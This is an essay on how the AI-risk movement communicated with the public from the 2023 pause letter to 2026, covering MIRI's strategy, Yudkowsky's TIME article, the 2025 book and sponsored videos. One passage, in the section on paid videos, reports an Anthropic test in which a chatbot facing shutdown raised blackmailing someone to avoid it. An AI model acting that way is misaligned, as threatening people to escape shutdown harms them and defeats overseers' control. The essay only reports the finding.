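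More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter. Hurst (2023) names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari among them. None of the leading companies paused, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company the month the letter came out. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reports that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings.

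The institute had an interest in crediting its own letter. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter, and legislators could see for themselves what it did. Aguirre (2024) said a year later in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had "sparked a global debate", a more modest and fairly safe claim. One critic who also wanted to slow AI later called the letter "maximally provocative and minimally impactful".

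Yudkowsky thought the institute had asked for far too little. A week after the letter, his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023) demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every specialised AI chip sold. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, which went well beyond his remark about bombing data centres.

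Only a year earlier, in a passage that Grace quotes, he had written that "this isn't primarily a social-political problem, of just getting people to listen". He changed his approach partly because friends told him that people outside the technology industry, when they first heard about the risk, said that perhaps nobody should build AGI. The day after the article appeared, an interviewer asked why he had written it, since governments were unlikely to agree. He answered, "I assumed that this concept had no popular support. Maybe I assumed incorrectly."

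For more than twenty years, one of the main reasons for working quietly had been the belief that the public would not listen, and Yudkowsky was admitting that he had never checked it. A group could be right to avoid a mass campaign and still wrong to say nothing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the group thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the public will respond sensibly. A campaign gains 50 units if the public does and loses 20 if it does not, so on average it loses 13, and silence is better. Now suppose the group can first run a survey that uses up one unit but reveals how the public will respond. If it campaigns only when the answer is favourable, it gains an average of 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4 units. A real survey would have carried hardly any of the dangers the strategists associated with publicity.

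*Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, MIRI reported, and a journalist asked about it at a White House press briefing. A reader of the Less Wrong copy wrote that until that week, most of the public had not known that AI researchers were having this argument.

Effective altruists were divided over the article on their forum. Some expected it to alienate people. One called the plan "absolutely insane" for anybody who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent, and another replied that even a 15 per cent chance would make AGI much more frightening than nuclear war. A third thought Yudkowsky might have damaged everyone else's credibility when there were only a few major news stories about AI risk, but no longer could, because Geoffrey Hinton, Musk and Harari were all talking about it by then. If that is right, scientists feared being seen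 as cranks partly because so few people were speaking publicly about AI risk, and every scientist who kept quiet for that reason helped to keep the number low.

### Why so few had prepared

In the summer of 2023, a long-time reader of Less Wrong asked on the site why the field had been so unprepared for the public's attention. Leaving technical research aside, the reader said, somebody could have used the previous 10 or 15 years to train people to speak to the media, write explanations for every level of education, prepare answers to predictable headlines, and find allies in politics. The reader admitted that this was much easier to see in hindsight.

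Many respondents said there had been too few of them. A former FHI staff member recalled a discussion there in about 2019 of the growing hostility between researchers who worried about extinction and those who worked on "AI ethics", which covers harms such as bias and surveillance. He expected the quarrel to erupt once AI risk became mainstream and suggested sending people from each side to the other's conferences, but nobody had time to organise it. The quarrel did erupt in March 2023, when several prominent AI ethics researchers attacked the pause letter for dwelling on imaginary dangers.

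FHI had also begun a project to test ways of explaining existential risk to the public. It "went nowhere", he wrote, because problems that each needed a whole organisation got about a fifth of one junior person's time. Senior people were busy with work he still considered more valuable, such as *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. United Nations officials had read the book, and he thought this partly explained why the Security Council was discussing AI in 2023.

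His account is persuasive about FHI, but the movement was partly responsible for the shortage. By 2019 AI safety had rich donors who could have paid for press officers. Organisations had spent years recruiting people who liked long essays and mathematics, most of whom did not want to go on television. A volunteer who had been building introductory websites said the community had "relatively few do-ers compared to thinkers", and that the thinkers sometimes discouraged attempts to reach a broad audience. In mid-2022 a contest for short, persuasive lines about AI risk drew complaints on Less Wrong that it was too political. One of its organisers said such attitudes had put people off the kind of advocacy that many users of the site later wanted. Nearly all the entries were also poor, which suggests that people had little practice at this kind of writing.

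Others argued that plans made in advance would have gone out of date. Nobody knew which policies to ask for or which objections to expect, so the plans would have needed rewriting every couple of years. Many people had also expected a small group to build AGI suddenly in a basement, which would have made political preparation useless. This is a fair defence of not writing slogans in 2010, but it works less well for policy. Bill Hibbard's 2003 proposals for controlling powerful chips and licensing developers aged much better than his proposal for the AI's goal. Skills also last longer than slogans, so a researcher who learned to give clear interviews in 2015 could still have given them in 2023.

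A related defence was that the public had not been interested. One participant wrote that for 15 years ordinary people had cared vastly more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and that nothing had suggested this would change as abruptly as it did. He listed people who had done useful public work anyway, including Rob Miles, who began his YouTube channel in 2017, and Kelsey Piper, who began writing for *Vox* in 2018. He thought it would have made little sense to take technical researchers with no talent for persuasion away from their work and put them in charge of media outreach. But some modest preparation would still have been worthwhile while interest was low.

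One participant rejected the question and thought public communication had gone "pretty dang well" since ChatGPT. Leading researchers took extinction seriously, newspapers were often sympathetic, and the British government was spending millions of pounds on safety. He credited 20 years of groundwork. But much of that groundwork was books and articles that anyone could read, so it is better evidence for patient public writing than for silence.

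The head of the Center for AI Safety said he had seen the change coming. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming anxious about AI, and he expected Google to start treating language models as a threat to its search engine. He cut back his technical work to write for experts and the public, and held one finished paper for months to publish it after GPT-4 came out. His organisation collected the signatures for the 2023 extinction statement soon afterwards, so even a year of preparation seems to have helped a good deal.

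Washington also had people working on AI policy. Someone who had lived there for a year and a half knew 10 to 20 of them fairly well and had met perhaps 100 more, most of whom had started before 2022. They had ideas about controlling chips, and the government had already restricted chip sales to China. But they generally put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and they had not been preparing to ask for a halt. A researcher at an AI company said he had expected the community's requests to grow gradually as more people were convinced. If he had known how suddenly things would change, he said, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance.

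### MIRI catches up

MIRI sent its supporters no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, so they received none when ChatGPT arrived or in the months that followed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that the organization's top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change".

MIRI had explained the decision in January. Its earlier outreach had mostly addressed people who might do technical work. It had since lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, had attended a Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. One of his researchers disagreed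 in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research and would achieve more by giving technical evidence to government scientists and AI companies than by making philosophical arguments to the public.

In May 2024, MIRI set out its communications strategy, which aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She refused. She said many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and people who agreed with MIRI in private were giving the public a "watered-down version". She also argued that audiences were tired of ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a demand as large as MIRI's would never succeed unless policymakers understood the full reason for it.

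The last of these arguments is the most convincing, because nobody gives up an industry worth trillions of dollars over a vague concern. But bluntness could damage MIRI's credibility if it is mistaken. One critic of the plan put the chance of extinction this century below 20 per cent and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80. He also complained that MIRI's theory had produced no surprising predictions that anyone could check. Another reader worried that if researchers seemed to make progress on safety, MIRI would lose the credibility to warn about anything else. A MIRI employee accepted the risk and thought people *should* trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong.

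According to the strategy, staffing was MIRI's main obstacle, because it was hard to find people who wrote very well, kept to valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook. MIRI was already short of Yudkowsky's time and energy, and it wanted another spokesperson. The manager asked people who had "largely kept silent" over the years to start talking to their friends and families. The following table gives some idea of how long it took to build a campaign from almost nothing.

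| What MIRI needed | When it had it |
|---|---|
| A new communications manager | About May 2023 |
| A published communications strategy | May 2024 |
| A short book for general readers | September 2025 |
| A draft treaty | September 2025 |
| Someone to measure which arguments worked | Still needed in December 2025 |

MIRI published a sample treaty two and a half years after Yudkowsky had asked for a treaty in *TIME*. The sample, mentioned in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), was meant to show that a worldwide halt was possible to enact. An earlier draft probably would not have produced a halt in 2023, since no major government wanted one. But senators were asking basic questions about extinction at the time, and a draft to give them would have been useful.

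### The book and the paid videos

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), the institute's president, Nate Soares, argued for speaking plainly because listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. Listeners will treat belief in the danger as shameful if the speaker presents it that way, he wrote, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker describes it as an obvious threat. Soares had seen both reactions but had not tested his claim in an experiment. If he is right, the researchers who softened their message to avoid ridicule may have attracted some of it by doing so.

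Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered reading groups help and possibly free copies. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list (MIRI, 2025), and their interviews and appearances received millions of views. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, praised it, as did a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some reviewers called it essential, while others dismissed it.

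MIRI said in a fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. There is some public evidence for this claim, as Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing and recommended it. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

Other groups paid for an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI also paid an established creator to make a video that received 1.6 million views, and sponsored an episode of the popular series SciShow that received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content and had funded 30 projects. Another programme supported experienced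 video makers for eight weeks, provided that 60 per cent of what they posted was about AI's effects on society.

Sponsors can evidently buy attention quickly, so the lack of an audience in 2023 was easier to fix than the lack of spokespeople or policies. But attention is a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who presented the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". A critic of the campaigns complained that even channels with millions of views mostly asked viewers to sign up for newsletters rather than take political action.

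Paid and popular videos can also distort the message, much as effective altruists had feared in the previous decade. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the idea of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using another detail from the same research paper. It then received 10 million views, but nobody had found out what viewers believed after watching it.

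### Suspicion of people who worked in private

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes wealthy technology donors spending about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their spending supplied trained people to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it also made the cause look like the project of a few billionaires. In October 2023 journalists reported that Open Philanthropy's money was helping to pay AI policy advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most people learned of the arrangement from its critics, although it had not been secret.

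The Less Wrong reader who asked about preparation in 2023 suggested that the field should have placed a whole generation in policy jobs "like sleeper cell agents". Participants in the discussion did not think anyone had done this on that scale. If the field had tried, it would have given its opponents a strong story to use against it.

By 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Industry-backed political groups said AI safety advocates wanted regulation that would favour Anthropic, in which Jaan Tallinn and other donors to AI safety had invested early. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo denied that advocates were raising the alarm to help AI companies, but worried that many were "too cozy" with those companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

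Some suspicion was probably unavoidable. Elmore thought people naturally look for a hidden motive when a chief executive says AI might kill everyone and then keeps building it. But an organisation with thousands of ordinary members would have been harder to describe as a billionaire's project. PauseAI, which tried to build that kind of membership, started only in 2023.

MIRI's secrecy about its research also affected its public campaign. When it asked for donations in December 2025, one reader of the appeal wanted a list of what it had produced in recent years and what each project had cost. The reader believed that MIRI had hidden most of its work because the information was dangerous. An employee said this was exaggerated and that MIRI had other reasons for not publishing such a list. But the reader's assumption was understandable, because MIRI had kept its research private by default for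 years.

### "Too successful too soon"

Some people thought the campaigners of 2023 had made the opposite mistake. That year, a researcher warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that efforts to raise awareness "may have been too successful too soon". The researcher thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, but scientists and political leaders were already staking their reputations on the danger. By 2028, the researcher suggested, AI might have brought large benefits and some familiar harms, such as bias, but nothing close to a catastrophe. People would then remember the alarm of 2023 as silly, just when the real danger was approaching and society needed to act.

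The author did not say the publicity had been wrong. The author advised advocates to admit uncertainty about dates, cooperate with AI ethics researchers on shared proposals such as licensing and outside testing, and avoid triumphalism, since advocates might lose the argument again within five years.

One commenter replied that AI would keep becoming more impressive even if the most dangerous kind was decades away, so nobody in 2033 would think the warnings of 2023 had been about nothing. The author considered this a strong objection and thought it plausible or even likely. A more pessimistic commenter expected that if people enjoyed using AI and saw no disaster, they would conclude that the "doomers" had held back something wonderful.

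For about two years, the pessimist seemed to be right. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. That August, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and nothing terrible happened, Sacks declared that the doomers' predictions had been wrong. Yudkowsky had said in 2023 that GPT-5 would probably not end the world, but few people remember that sort of qualification.

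The mood then changed. *AI #185* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, amid the open warnings that accompanied Jacob Coxon's resignation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment was not keeping pace with AI's abilities and that developers would need ways to cooperate and slow down. An OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, less than two weeks after its training began. Anyone who had expected AI to look harmless and a little disappointing by the late 2020s had predicted the wrong direction of change.

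The forecast was for 2028, so part of it could still come true. AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale the 2023 letters described, and politicians may tire of warnings if none occurs. But advocates still gained support a year after the 2025 backlash, which suggests that the public can lose interest in a warning and return to it when the evidence changes.

Another reason for caution was that public warnings might also encourage violence. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, an OpenAI executive blamed the doomers' language. An online account in the name of the man accused of the attack had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His lawyer said he was in acute psychosis, so it is hard to know how much the book influenced him.

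### Whether the quiet people changed their minds

Yudkowsky came closest to saying that he had been wrong, at least about the public. MIRI put more weight on changed circumstances, saying that ChatGPT had changed what people were willing to discuss and that technical research had made too little progress. When Less Wrong's staff recommended Soares's essay to readers in 2025, one staff member admitted having sometimes been more cautious about stating such views "than I now wish I had been".

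Other researchers still defended their choices. The one who had joined an AI company said that his plan of quietly advising people who make important decisions had "fared pretty well", though outsiders would see little evidence of it. The former FHI employee thought that "even in retrospect" his research and teaching had been better uses of his time than trying to prevent the quarrel with AI ethics researchers.

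Polls give some support to both explanations. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following August, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. Most of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT, well before MIRI's book or most of the paid videos. But the proportion worried about losing control of AI hardly changed when ChatGPT appeared, and Grace's conversations with drivers mostly took place before the pandemic. Many people were apparently willing to take the danger seriously before anyone asked them to, although nobody knows whether that was already true in 2005.
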